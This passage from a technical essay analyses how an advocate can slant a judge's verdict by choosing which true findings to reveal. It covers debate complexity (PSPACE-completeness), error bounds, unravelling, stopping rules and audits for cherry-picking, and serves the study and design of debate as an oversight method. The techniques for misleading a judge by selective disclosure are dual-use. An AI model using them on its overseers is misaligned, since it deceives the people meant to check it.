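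2. Otherwise, look up the values with t − 1 turns left after a pass and after each possible reveal.
3. If it is the turn of the advocate for H, keep the highest of these values. If it is the opponent's turn, keep the lowest.

With 20 findings and five turns each, the advocates can produce about 670 billion sequences of ten reveals, even if neither passes. Only 616,666 sets contain at most ten findings. A position combines one of these sets with the number of turns left, so the analyst has fewer than seven million positions to solve. The table described earlier for listing every selection supplies the posteriors.

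Reachable intervals can further reduce the number of positions the analyst must examine. From any position, the final posterior must lie between the lowest and highest values that the remaining turns could produce if one advocate controlled all of them. The analyst can skip the position if the top of that interval is no higher than what the advocate for H can already guarantee with another move, or if the bottom is no lower than what the opponent can already guarantee with another move.

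For example, suppose each side has one turn in the benchmark dispute, and the analyst has found that opening with R guarantees the advocate for H a posterior of at least 0.273. If the advocate opened with W instead, no single further finding could raise the posterior above 0.273, so the analyst can rule out W. Opening with J could still lead to 0.799, so the analyst has to check the replies. The analyst can stop on reaching the reply W, because it limits the final posterior to 0.142, which is below what R guarantees. When exact intervals are too hard to compute, only outside bounds are safe for ruling out openings.

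A lone advocate without a budget can choose the best selection in each independent group and multiply the results. This shortcut fails in a debate with limited turns, because a turn used on one group can't be used on another. For example, a single copy of the J–T structure has no order gap when debated alone, but two copies debated together have one.

### Scheduled turns and PSPACE

In general, finding best play is even harder than finding a single advocate's best selection. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes. It contains NP^PP, and researchers believe it is larger.

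The standard hard problem for PSPACE is the quantified Boolean formula problem, or QBF. *2^3 Quantified Boolean Formula Games and Their Complexities* (Burke, 2014) describes it as a game. Two players take turns setting the variables of a formula to true or false, in a fixed order. One player wants the formula to be true and the other wants it to be false. The problem is to decide whether the player who wants it to be true can force a win.

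A debate can reproduce this game if each turn offers one scheduled finding, which the advocate whose turn it is must either reveal or pass on for good. The proof below is worked out here, by adapting the earlier network for a single advocate, and does not come from a published source. Take a formula with 2n variables, adding unused variables if necessary so that the players alternate:

1. Each variable becomes a finding X_i with no parents. Its prior probability of being true is 1/(8n), and it is in fact true.
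2. The rest of the network computes the formula, as before, and its output is H.
3. On turn i, the advocate who plays for the owner of variable i decides whether to reveal X_i.

As in the earlier proof, revealing X_i sets variable i to 1 for the judge, and passing leaves it almost certainly 0. After the last turn, the chance that at least one hidden finding is true is at most 2n × 1/(8n) = 1/4. The posterior on H is therefore at least 3/4 if the choices make the formula true and at most 1/4 if they make it false. The advocate for H can guarantee at least 3/4 exactly when the first player wins the formula game, and otherwise the opponent can hold the verdict to 1/4 or less. So deciding whether the verdict under best play exceeds 1/2 is at least as hard as QBF.

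The problem is also in PSPACE, because a program can explore one line of play at a time, reusing the same memory, and calculate each posterior by adding up the probabilities of complete states one by one. The scheduled debate is therefore PSPACE-complete. Allowing a small error does not make the problem easier, because any method whose verdict was always off by less than 1/4 would also solve QBF.

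The order in which the advocates decide can greatly change the verdict. Suppose H is true when exactly one of X₁ and X₂ is true, and each variable has a prior of 1/8. If the advocate for H first decides whether to reveal X₁, the opponent can make the same choice for X₂. The advocate for H then does best by passing, which gives a verdict of 0.219. If the opponent decides first, the advocate for H makes the opposite choice and reaches 0.875.

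The guarantee of reaching the total-evidence posterior does not apply to this game, because each advocate controls only half of the findings and cannot reveal one that the other has passed on. The proof does not settle how hard the game is when advocates may choose any finding on any turn, because passing on a finding would no longer set its variable to 0 if the opponent could reveal it later.

Related games with free choice are known to be hard. In one version, players pick any unset variable and give it either value. *Erdős-Selfridge Theorem for Nonmonotone CNFs* (2022) calls this version "unordered" to distinguish it from QBF, and Burke lists this kind of game as PSPACE-complete. A game on formulas without "not", in which one player always sets variables to true and the other always sets them to false, is also PSPACE-complete. According to *Arc Kayles is PSPACE-complete* (2026), letting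 the players of that game pass or choose either value does not change who wins. But in all these games a player can permanently fix a variable at 0, while revealing a true finding in the network above can only fix a variable at 1. A proof for free choice would therefore need a different network. It would also have to limit the number of turns, because with enough turns for either advocate to reveal everything, solving the game takes only one calculation of P(H | e).

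## What the width says about a debate

The reachable interval does not depend on how a debate runs. The judge sees some subset of the true findings no matter who moves first or how well the debaters play. A face-value judge's verdict therefore always lies in the interval, which limits how wrong the verdict can be.

### The error bound

Let m and M be the lowest and highest reachable posteriors, and let t be the total-evidence posterior. A verdict between m and M can miss t by at most the larger of

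M − t and t − m

In the benchmark dispute, these distances are 0.799 − 0.358 = 0.441 and 0.358 − 0.059 = 0.299. Any procedure that shows the judge some of the four findings leaves the verdict within 0.441 of t. An unopposed advocate for H can produce an error of exactly that size.

The larger distance is always between half the width and the whole width. An analyst who knows only that the width is 0.1 can therefore guarantee an error of at most 0.1. A width of 0.740 means that some selection misses t by at least 0.370, but the width doesn't show whether an opponent would leave that selection unchallenged. In a long enough debate between two fully informed advocates, the error is zero.

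A narrow interval guarantees that an advocate can't change the posterior much by choosing which findings to reveal, but the interval can be narrow only if the full record changes the probability of H only slightly. The interval contains both the prior and t, the posterior given the full record, so its width is at least the distance between them. If the full record raises the probability of H from 0.2 to 0.9, the width is at least 0.7, even if every finding favours H. A wide interval therefore doesn't show that the evidence conflicts.

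The order gap that Kovařík and Carey study supplies a lower bound to set beside this upper one, because the error in the worse order is at least half the gap. In the earlier dispute about two jumps in a model's scores, with one turn each, the verdict was 0.271 or 0.398 depending on who moved first, and t was 0.356. The reachable interval there runs from 0.200 to 0.637, which gives:

| Quantity | Value |
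|---|---|
| Half the order gap | 0.064 |
| Actual error in the worse order | 0.085 |
| Upper bound from the interval | 0.281 |

Here the lower bound comes much closer to the actual error than the upper bound does.

### Many weak findings

Suppose 50 independent tests bear on H, and each gives the right answer 60% of the time. A favourable result multiplies the odds of H by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and an adverse one divides them by 1.5. The prior odds are even, H is false, and the results match the average split of 20 favourable and 30 adverse.

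An advocate who shows only the favourable results brings the odds to 1.5^20, or about 3,300 to 1 for H. An opponent who shows only the adverse ones reaches about 190,000 to 1 against. All 50 results together give a probability of 0.017. The same split with fewer tests gives:

| Tests | Lowest posterior | Highest posterior | Width | All tests shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.229 | 0.692 | 0.464 | 0.400 |
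| 10 | 0.081 | 0.835 | 0.754 | 0.308 |
| 20 | 0.008 | 0.962 | 0.955 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.000005 | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | 0.017 |

As tests accumulate, a judge who sees the full record gets closer to the truth, but a lone advocate has more findings to choose from, so the interval spreads over almost the whole range. The extreme in favor of H is the more harmful one, because odds of 3,300 to 1 for H miss t by 0.983. The odds of 190,000 to 1 against H look more dramatic but miss t by only 0.017.

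Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner simulate this kind of selection in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018). Their scientists compare a familiar treatment with a slightly better new one, and policy makers update by Bayes' rule on the results they hear. A propagandist passes on only the genuine results that happen to favour the worse treatment. In many of the simulations, the scientists converge on the truth while the policy makers become nearly certain of the opposite. Some policy makers count a result twice because they hear it from both a scientist and the propagandist, but a weaker form of the pattern persists without double counting.

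In this model, the propagandist can do almost nothing when each study is large enough, because hardly any results favor the worse treatment. A propagandist who pays for research therefore does best to split it into the smallest possible studies. With 1,000 trials to run, the extreme strategy is to treat each trial as a separate study and publish only those in which the better treatment failed.

The same thing happens with the 50 tests if five laboratories ran ten each and each must report all ten results together. Suppose they found 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 favourable results. The highest posterior an advocate for H can reach is then 0.692, by showing only the last laboratory's report, instead of 0.9997. The full record still gives 0.017.

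Giving each side equal time does not solve the problem. If the two advocates alternate, each favourable result cancels an adverse one, and after 20 turns each the verdict is still 0.5. The order gap is zero, but the error is 0.483. The judge reaches 0.017 only if the debate continues until the opponent has shown all ten remaining results. Weatherall and colleagues similarly find that a journalist who reports one result for each side in every round slows the policy makers' acceptance of the better treatment, even though the journalist does not intend to mislead anyone.

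### Choosing only when to stop

An advocate has much less power to sway the judge if they must present the tests in the order the laboratories ran them and can choose only when to stop. A lucky streak in the early results could still mislead the judge, but such streaks are rare.

If H is false, each test is favourable with probability 0.4, so the average factor by which it multiplies the odds is

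0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1/1.5 = 1

The likelihood ratio therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and makes a series of fair bets. If H is false, Ville's inequality (1939) implies that the chance of the ratio ever reaching K is at most 1/K. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) gives the short general proof. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the betting version, in which a gambler making fair bets has at most a 50% chance of ever doubling their money.

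A gambler who plans to quit on reaching K is still making fair bets, so the average holding remains 1. If the gambler reaches K with probability p, those cases contribute at least p × K to the average. The other cases cannot lower it, because the holding is never negative, so p × K cannot exceed 1.

The difference between stopping and selecting is very large:

| Likelihood ratio for a false H | Chance of ever reaching it by stopping | Chance of reaching it by selecting from 50 tests |
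|---|---|---|
| 11.4 | 0.088 | Almost 1 |
| 3,325 | 0.0003 | 0.55 |

The stopping column allows an unlimited number of tests. Its entries equal 1/K exactly because the ratio moves in steps of 1.5 and lands on each K. In most applications the ratio jumps past K, so the true chance is less than 1/K.

De la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, calculate by how much. For a likelihood ratio, they split the gambler's average of 1 into three parts:

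- K times the chance of reaching K
- the average amount by which the ratio jumps past K
- the average contribution of sequences that have not reached K by the end

Suppose the data are flips of a fair coin and the rival hypothesis is that the coin lands heads 90% of the time. The ratio reaches 20 within 50 flips with probability 0.035, below the permitted maximum of 0.05, almost entirely because the ratio jumps past 20 instead of landing exactly on it. If the rival hypothesis is 60% heads, the probability of reaching 20 within 150 flips is 0.0295, mostly because many sequences have yet to reach 20 by then.

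Ville's inequality limits the highest value the ratio ever reaches, so it also covers an advocate who knows all the results and picks the best stopping point in hindsight. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, note that the betting framework also allows switching to a different experiment, if the choice uses only results already revealed. The protection disappears once the advocate uses results the judge has not seen to choose the next finding. It also depends on the judge having the right probabilities for the findings when H is false.

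Ordinary significance tests offer no such protection, and a researcher who keeps adding data and retesting can expect to get a significant result eventually. Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. Ramdas and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

The inequality limits the chance of a misleading record before anyone knows the results, not the error in a particular record. If the advocate in the benchmark dispute must present J, T, R and W in that order, the interval shrinks from 0.059–0.799 to 0.200–0.690, which is still wide. The advocate reaches the upper end by stopping just before W. But moving from the prior to 0.690 requires a likelihood ratio of 8.92, and if H is false, the chance of ever reaching a ratio that high in a fixed order is at most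 0.112.

### More informative measures

The judge often has to make a decision, such as whether to rule against the developer, based on whether the probability of H exceeds some threshold. Selection can change that decision only if the interval crosses the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a selection could change the ruling when the interval runs from 0.49 to 0.52, but not when it runs from 0.55 to 0.95, even though the second interval is much wider.

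In the benchmark dispute, the full record does not produce a ruling at a threshold of 0.5, but an advocate for H can obtain one. Only four of the sixteen selections produce a ruling, and all four include R and omit W. The highest posterior with W shown is 0.498, so an opponent who can reveal W can prevent the ruling.

That suggests counting the replies, or further findings, needed to bring the verdict back near t. After J and R the verdict is 0.799. Showing W lowers it to 0.498, barely enough to reverse the ruling, and adding T brings it to 0.358, which equals t and so removes the error completely.

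The count has to allow for replies that overshoot t. If the opponent has shown only W, the verdict is 0.059. Revealing R raises it to 0.273, which is 0.085 below t. Adding J raises it to 0.498, which is further from t than 0.273 was, and adding T then brings it back to t, at 0.358. An advocate with only one reply would bring the verdict closest to t by showing R.

With the 50 weak tests, an advocate who shows the 20 favourable results raises the posterior to 0.9997. The opponent must then reply with 20 unfavourable results to return it to 0.5, and with all 30 to reach t. The widths of the two examples, 0.740 and 0.9997, don't show how many more replies the second one needs. For independent findings, an analyst can count the replies needed by taking the strongest opposing findings first. In other small networks, the analyst can find the number from the table of posteriors for every selection.

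When time is short, the interval under a budget is more realistic than the full one. A budget of two findings leaves the interval in the benchmark dispute unchanged, but with the 50 weak tests, a budget of three narrows it from almost the whole range to 0.229–0.771.

A budget narrows the interval, but the error can still exceed the interval's width because t may lie outside it. Here t is 0.017 and the interval is 0.543 wide. Even the most accurate selection of three tests gives a posterior 0.212 away from t, and the worst gives one 0.754 away. The analyst should therefore measure the distance from t to each end of the interval.

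All these measures describe one particular set of true findings. Someone designing a debate before the facts are known may care more about the average over all the records that could have turned up. Kovařík and Carey accordingly define accuracy on average over possible worlds as well as in the worst one. For the benchmark network, the four findings could have taken sixteen combinations of values. Weighting each combination by its probability gives:

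| Quantity | In the actual record | Average over possible records |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest posterior | 0.059 | 0.041 |
| Total-evidence posterior | 0.358 | 0.200 |
| Highest posterior | 0.799 | 0.474 |
| Width | 0.740 | 0.433 |

The average total-evidence posterior must equal the prior. The actual record is easier to slant than most because it contains strong findings on both sides. If the model never saw the test questions, the full record would still wrongly put the probability of H above 0.5 in 3.8% of cases. An unopposed advocate for H could do so in 24% of cases by choosing which findings to reveal.

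### Evidence not yet observed

Several established measures of a verdict's stability sound similar to these but concern evidence that nobody has observed yet. The same-decision probability is the chance that a decision would not change if the decision-maker observed certain further variables. Chen, Choi and Darwiche (2014) illustrate it in *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability* with two sensors that both read positive, which gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.88, above the threshold of 0.6. Each sensor may be working, stuck or giving reversed readings, so there are nine combinations. The hypothesis stays above the threshold in four of them, and the same-decision probability is their total probability, 0.975.

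The posterior's distance from the threshold is a poor guide to whether further observations could change the decision. Chen and colleagues compare two networks with a threshold of 0.5. In one, the posterior is 0.775 and the same-decision probability is 0.781. In the other, the posterior is only 0.599, but no further observation could change the decision.

The maximum a posteriori (MAP) hypothesis is the most probable hypothesis given the evidence. Kwisthout (2022), in *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence*, calls it MAP-independent of some unobserved variables if it would remain the most probable whatever their values. For a yes-or-no hypothesis and a threshold of 1/2, this is the same as a same-decision probability of 1. Guaranteeing a result can take many more facts than making it nearly certain. According to *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*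 (2025), a set of facts that fixes a linear model's output with probability 0.999999 can be arbitrarily smaller than the smallest set that guarantees it.

Checking variables one at a time can miss an interaction, as it did for T and J. In one of Kwisthout's examples, a hypothesis has probability 0.42 or 0.26 depending on one unobserved variable, and 0.44 or 0.30 depending on another. Neither variable alone can make the hypothesis more likely than not, but one combination of their values raises its probability to 0.6.

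In *Efficient search for relevance explanations using MAP-independence in Bayesian networks*, Valero-Leal, Bielza and colleagues (2023) prove that if a set of unobserved variables could change the most probable hypothesis, every larger set containing it could too. This greatly reduces the search, but it doesn't hold for replies with known values. For example, with W shown and a threshold of 0.4, revealing R and J raises the posterior above the threshold, and adding T lowers it back below.

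The reachable interval is also easier to calculate than the same-decision probability. When findings are independent given H, sorting them is enough to find the interval, but Chen and colleagues prove that calculating the same-decision probability is NP-hard even then. The calculation has to add up the probabilities of all the combinations of unseen values that preserve the decision. Their algorithm saves time by finding the strongest support and opposition that the remaining variables could provide. If even the strongest opposition would leave the decision unchanged, the algorithm counts all the remaining combinations at once. It handled a network with 30 unseen variables in about 16 seconds, while brute force did not finish within 20 minutes.

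Neither measure protects a face-value judge from a slanted selection. Suppose the judge in the benchmark dispute has seen J and R, has reached a posterior of 0.799, and wonders whether it is safe to rule at a threshold of 0.5 without learning T and W. The decision would change only if T and W were both true. In the judge's network, the probability of that given J and R is 0.170, so the same-decision probability is 0.830. But both are true, which is why the advocate withheld them. The 0.830 would be appropriate if nobody had looked at T and W before deciding what to show.

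## When the judge allows for what was left out

A face-value judge who has seen J and R in the benchmark dispute ends with a posterior of 0.799. A warier judge would wonder why the advocate for H has produced no result on fresh questions. If the advocate's decision to stay silent depends on the result, the silence is itself evidence and has a likelihood ratio. To calculate that ratio, the judge needs a view of which findings the advocate holds and what the advocate wants.

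### Unravelling

If the judge knows both of these things, the advocate can't gain anything by hiding a finding. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reach this result for a party who can withhold facts but not misstate them. Economists call the argument unravelling, because any plan to stay silent fails step by step.

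Suppose a finding has five equally probable values, which would bring the posterior on H to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The judge knows that the advocate has the result and is arguing for H. If the advocate stayed silent whatever the value, silence would tell the judge nothing and the posterior would stay at the average, 0.5. An advocate with one of the two best values would then do better to show it, and the judge would have to lower the estimate for those who remain silent:

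| Values still hidden | Posterior after silence | Values now better disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.5 | 0.7 and 0.9 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.1, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | None |

In the end only the worst value stays hidden, and the judge reads silence as exactly that value.

Milgrom's proof replaces the rounds with an equilibrium, in which each side's behaviour is the best response to the other's. The advocate can always disclose everything, so the equilibrium posterior is never below the one the full record would give. But both posteriors must equal the prior when averaged over all the records that could have turned up. Since the equilibrium posterior is never lower and has the same average, the two must be equal for every record.

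The argument also works for several findings that interact. The judge assumes that the withheld findings have whatever combination of values is worst for the advocate. In the benchmark dispute, if the judge knows that the advocate for H holds all four results, the posteriors are:

| Findings shown | Face-value judge | Sceptical judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.003 |
| R | 0.600 | 0.044 |
| J, R | 0.799 | 0.358 |
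| J, R, W | 0.498 | 0.358 |
| All four | 0.358 | 0.358 |

The sceptical judge assumes whichever combination of withheld values is worst for the advocate. The true values are always among those combinations, so no selection can give a posterior above the full record's 0.358. Withholding only T and W still gives 0.358, because the worst values the judge can assume for them are the true ones.

This result is true only if the judge knows what the advocate holds and which side the advocate is on, the advocate can show everything, and the verdict responds to every small change in the judge's beliefs.

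### An advocate who may have nothing to hide

The condition most likely to fail is that the judge knows what the advocate holds. Suppose the advocate for H has shown J and R, and there is a one-half chance that this advocate has the result on fresh questions. An advocate who had it would show it if the score had dropped, since that supports H, and would hide it if the score had held. The probability of silence is therefore

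0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if H is true

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if H is false

Silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.9 = 2/3, which lowers the posterior from 0.799 to 0.726. If the judge is equally unsure whether the advocate has results from other tests, silence about T lowers it further, to 0.685.

Taking W alone again, the posterior depends on the chance that the advocate holds the result:

| Chance that the advocate holds the result | Likelihood ratio of silence | Posterior |
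|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.799 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.726 |
| 0.75 | 0.471 | 0.651 |
| 0.9 | 0.341 | 0.576 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.498 |

The posterior falls faster as the judge gets closer to being certain that the hidden result exists. Even if the judge is 90% sure that it exists, the advocate keeps much of the benefit of hiding it.

The figure of 0.726 is an average over two kinds of silent advocate. About 76% have no result, and the right posterior for them is 0.799. The other 24% are hiding an adverse result, and the right posterior for them is 0.498. The judge's figure is right on average but wrong for both groups, and it benefits advocates who are hiding a result at the expense of those who have none.

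The same uncertainty stops the unravelling in the example with five values. If the advocate has a one-half chance of having no result, silence gives a posterior of 0.414, and an advocate whose value is 0.1 or 0.3 does better by staying silent. Dye described this kind of outcome in 1985 for an advocate who may hold one piece of evidence or none.

*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) extends the analysis to large data sets whose size the judge does not know. The advocate can drop any observations, and does best by making the rest look like a complete data set from a more favourable world. Suppose tests are favourable 60% of the time if H is true and 40% if it is false. A laboratory that runs 3,000 tests when H is false gets about 1,200 favourable results and 1,800 adverse ones. By dropping 1,000 adverse results, it can present 2,000 tests of which 60% are favourable, as an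 honest laboratory with 2,000 tests would if H were true.

If the prior is even and the two sizes are equally likely, a judge who sees such a report can only return to 0.5. This hurts the small laboratory that has the truth on its side and helps the large one that doesn't. Gao finds more generally that parties with little data or a good case disclose everything and still meet scepticism, while parties with a lot of data and a bad case benefit. The outcome approaches full information as the judge's uncertainty about the amount of data shrinks.

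Sometimes the advocate can choose only where the record begins. In *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, Jiang (2022) considers a hedge fund that traded privately before opening to investors, who don't know when the private period started. The manager can drop the earliest returns but cannot select only the good weeks. Investors care about the number of high returns minus the number of low ones.

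Suppose the record, oldest week first, is low, high, low, high, high. The last two weeks contain two more high returns than low ones, and so do the last four, so a face-value investor would treat disclosure of either period alike. In Jiang's equilibrium, the manager discloses at least the last four weeks, because some funds with short records could not match the longer disclosure. The manager may also include unfavourable early weeks that a manager facing a face-value investor would always leave out. Jiang assumes that managers disclose everything whenever that is at least as good for them as hiding something, and that investors take unexpected disclosures at face value.

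An analyst who computes the highest and lowest posteriors for a judge who takes the revealed findings at face value may wrongly predict which findings an advocate would reveal to a judge who allows for omissions. The second judge also needs to know how likely the advocate is to have each finding, and the disclosures may not provide that information.

### Limited time, blunt verdicts and unclear interests

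A limit on how many findings can be shown gives the advocate an innocent reason to leave some out. Milgrom analyses a buyer who can take in only k of a seller's N observations, which are independent given the product's quality. In one equilibrium, the seller reports the k most favourable observations, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the weakest one reported.

How much the judge learns then depends on how hard it was to find k favourable results. Suppose the advocate may show three of the earlier 50 tests, each right 60% of the time, and the prior odds are even. A judge who takes three favourable results at face value moves to 0.771. But an advocate with 50 tests can almost always find three favourable results, whether H is true or false. A judge who knows this and knows that the advocate chose freely among the results stays at 0.5.

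Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, make a similar point about arguments that support an estimate without proving it. If someone picked an argument because it pushes the estimate as high as possible, the judge should also consider that no stronger one turned up. They show that the judge still needs to do this when hearing two opposed debaters. In one of their examples, each argument for a high value moves the estimate by twice as much as an argument for a low one, so alternating between the sides still pushes the estimate far too high.

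Unravelling also requires a verdict that can change in small steps. If the judge can only rule for or against H, an advocate who has disclosed enough to win has no reason to disclose more. Suppose, in the example of the finding with five values, that the judge rules for H at a posterior of 0.6 or more. With full disclosure, the advocate wins only with the two best values. But the advocate can truthfully say "It is not the lowest value" whenever one of the other four turns up. The posterior averaged over those four values is exactly 0.6, so the judge rules for H in all four cases, and an advocate with one of the two best values gains nothing by being more precise.

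In *Withholding Verifiable Information*, Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) work out how much a party can hide in this way. In their example, a product's quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer takes the product if its expected quality is at least 0.5, and adds an expensive extra if it is at least 0.75. A seller who profits only when the buyer takes both can disclose just whether quality is above 0.5. The average quality above 0.5 is 0.75, so a buyer who learns that quality is above 0.5 takes the extra, even when they would have declined it had they known the true quality.

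If the product alone earns half as much as the pair, the seller does best in an equilibrium where they group qualities from 0.25 to 0.3125 with those above 0.6875 and sell the extra to the whole group. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium here, and other equilibria give every level of profit between the two. The theory therefore can't predict how much an advocate will reveal.

The judge must also know which side the advocate is on. Suppose the judge wrongly believes that the advocate for H opposes it. The judge would then assume that the missing results on T and W support H, and after seeing J and R would report 0.968 instead of 0.358. An adviser with an undeclared interest can exploit this mistake.

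### Choosing a disclosure rule in advance

So far, the advocate has decided what to show after seeing the results. An advocate might instead commit to a rule beforehand, such as always publishing one kind of test and never another. The judge knows the rule and takes it into account when interpreting each disclosure.

*Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas, 2020) studies how hard it is to find the best rule. Its model lists the possible states of the world, the evidence available in each, and whether the judge should accept or reject the advocate's case. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee the advocate a success rate within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the best possible, where n is the number of states and ε is any number above 0. When n is large, this rules out almost any useful guarantee.

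This problem is hard for a different reason than picking a subset for a face-value judge. In the subset problem, the judge's network fixes what each selection means, and the hard part is searching and calculating for a single record. A disclosure rule has to cover every possible record, and the meaning of a disclosure depends on all the records that produce it. Moving one weak case from one disclosure to another may make the second unconvincing for every strong case assigned to it. The problem is hard even when the states are listed individually and the arithmetic is trivial.

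In one important exception, where a message such as silence is available in every state, Hoefer and colleagues have a fast exact method for the advocate. The judge's corresponding problem of announcing in advance what evidence will be enough stays hard. A fast method can guarantee at least half of the best achievable rate of correct decisions, but no fast method can guarantee a noticeably larger share unless P = NP.

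If neither side commits, a fast method always finds an equilibrium. Some equilibrium is as good for the judge as the best rule the judge could commit to, and even the worst is within a factor of two of it. The advocate's possible gain from commitment has no such limit.

### Bounding every reason for silence

A judge who can't estimate the probability that the advocate holds a finding might prefer not to guess. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2014) compares ways of handling missing facts. The usual method makes the face-value judge's assumption that facts are missing for reasons unrelated to their values, so the judge can ignore the gaps. At the other extreme, the conservative updating rule assumes almost nothing about why they are missing. The judge fills the gaps in every possible way, calculates a posterior for each, and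 reports the lowest and the highest.

After J and R, with T and W missing, there are four ways to fill the gaps:

| | W true | W false |
|---|---|---|
| T true | 0.358 | 0.899 |
| T false | 0.655 | 0.968 |

The judge reports a range from 0.358 to 0.968. Whatever the reason for the silence, the correct posterior is a weighted average of these four numbers, so it cannot fall outside the range. The lower end is also the posterior of a judge who knows that an advocate for H is hiding both results. For larger networks, the credal-network algorithms described earlier can search for both ends of the range.

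Allowing for what was left out often leaves the judge unable to rule either way, as it does here at a threshold of 0.5. A judge who has seen none of the four findings would report a range from 0.003 to 0.968. Zaffalon and Miranda themselves warn that the rule gives "much too weak" conclusions when the judge knows why some facts are missing.

Under their own rule, the judge averages over facts that went missing for unrelated reasons and considers every possible value only for the rest. If T is missing because a server failed, and only the silence on W is suspicious, the range narrows to 0.498–0.941. In their medical example, a doctor knows two of seven facts about a patient, which leaves 32 ways to fill the gaps. If three of the five missing facts are missing at random, only four ways remain, and ruling out two that make no sense leaves two.

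The narrower range is only as reliable as the judge's reasons for drawing conclusions from what was left out. Zaffalon and Miranda point out that we usually cannot tell from the data we have why other data are missing.

### Detecting a slanted selection

An auditor could try to catch the advocate instead. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, test how well this works for one kind of selective disclosure. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed a model's decision. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work, without mentioning that she would also have got it if she had been a man.

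Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if another available explanation ranks higher by the provider's real criterion, such as changing the fewest facts. One better explanation is enough to prove cherry-picking, but ruling it out requires checking every explanation the provider could have produced. An auditor who knows nothing about the model, the method or the criterion cannot detect cherry-picking, because any explanation could rank first under some combination of the three.

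An auditor with full access to the stated procedure can still miss selective reporting. In one experiment on census records, the provider claimed to prefer explanations that changed the fewest features, but secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who checked ten cases found nothing wrong. In the first 100 cases, eight explanations were worse than the stated criterion allowed. At that rate, a random sample of ten would miss all such explanations 43% of the time, and an auditor would need to check 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding one.

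That audit eventually worked because the provider had named a criterion that did not match the hidden one. A provider who looks at the explanations first can often find a respectable criterion that ranks the preferred one first. Randomness in the method also makes the selection harder to detect. Hinns and colleagues ran the method with many random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the runs that avoided sensitive features changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted runs, so quality scores could not reliably expose the selection.

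Restricting the provider's options makes some omissions detectable. If a bank claims to use a linear model, but its explanations follow a pattern no linear model can produce, its description of the procedure must be false or incomplete. But an auditor who reproduces a reported result exactly has shown only that the procedure could have produced it. The provider may have run the procedure many times and withheld the other results.

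### Rules for a debate's designer

Since later audits catch so little, Hinns and colleagues recommend limiting the provider's choices beforehand. A debate's designer can do the same with a fixed list of findings. The parties agree which tests count before anyone runs them, so the judge can see from an empty entry that a result is missing. In the benchmark dispute, putting the fresh-question test on such a list, and making sure it is run, would lower the posterior of a judge who allows for silence from 0.726 to 0.498.

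The list must specify each test's name and procedure, including any random seeds. Otherwise, an advocate could run a test repeatedly and enter the best result. Someone other than the advocate must also confirm that each test took place. A face-value judge would ignore an empty entry, so the designer can fill it with the value least favourable to the advocate. That is fair only if the advocate could have supplied the result. If the test never ran, the judge's posterior would drop from 0.799 to 0.498 without justification.

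A duty to disclose goes further, because it also covers findings that nobody thought to list. It works even with a face-value judge and a yes-or-no ruling, where voluntary disclosure can fail. But it is hard to enforce. Milgrom observes that full disclosure in the basic model depends on the buyer being able to verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know." Gao notes that it is easier to check whether data are real than whether they are complete, and that even mandatory rules leave the sender much discretion over which observations count.

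The designer therefore needs an independent record of what the advocate knew, such as laboratory logs, and a penalty for hiding findings. If a hidden finding is discovered one time in ten, the penalty must be at least ten times what the advocate gains by hiding it.

Letting the judge ask questions requires less record-keeping but a better-informed judge, who has to know that a test on fresh questions is possible before asking for its result. The judge can use the network to help choose a question. After J and R, an adverse answer about T would lower the posterior only to 0.690, while one about W would lower it to 0.498. A judge who rules at 0.5 and can ask only one question should therefore ask about W.

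The advocate must also be required to answer, and the judge needs some way to check a reply of "We never ran that test." If the judge can't check that reply, the judge learns no more from it than from silence. Hoefer and colleagues describe earlier work by Glazer and Rubinstein, which found that when the judge can check only one of many facts, the best policy may involve choosing which one at random. In a related model by Carroll and Egorov, the judge decides which fact to check after hearing the advocate's claims.

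## How real judges respond to selected evidence

The face-value judge and the sceptical judge are idealisations. Real judges, whether people, image classifiers or language models, can reach a wrong verdict because they saw a slanted selection of findings, because the order or wording influenced them, or because they misinterpreted the findings. The reachable interval covers only the effect of selection, but most experiments mix that effect with those of presentation and reasoning.

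### Image classifiers as judges

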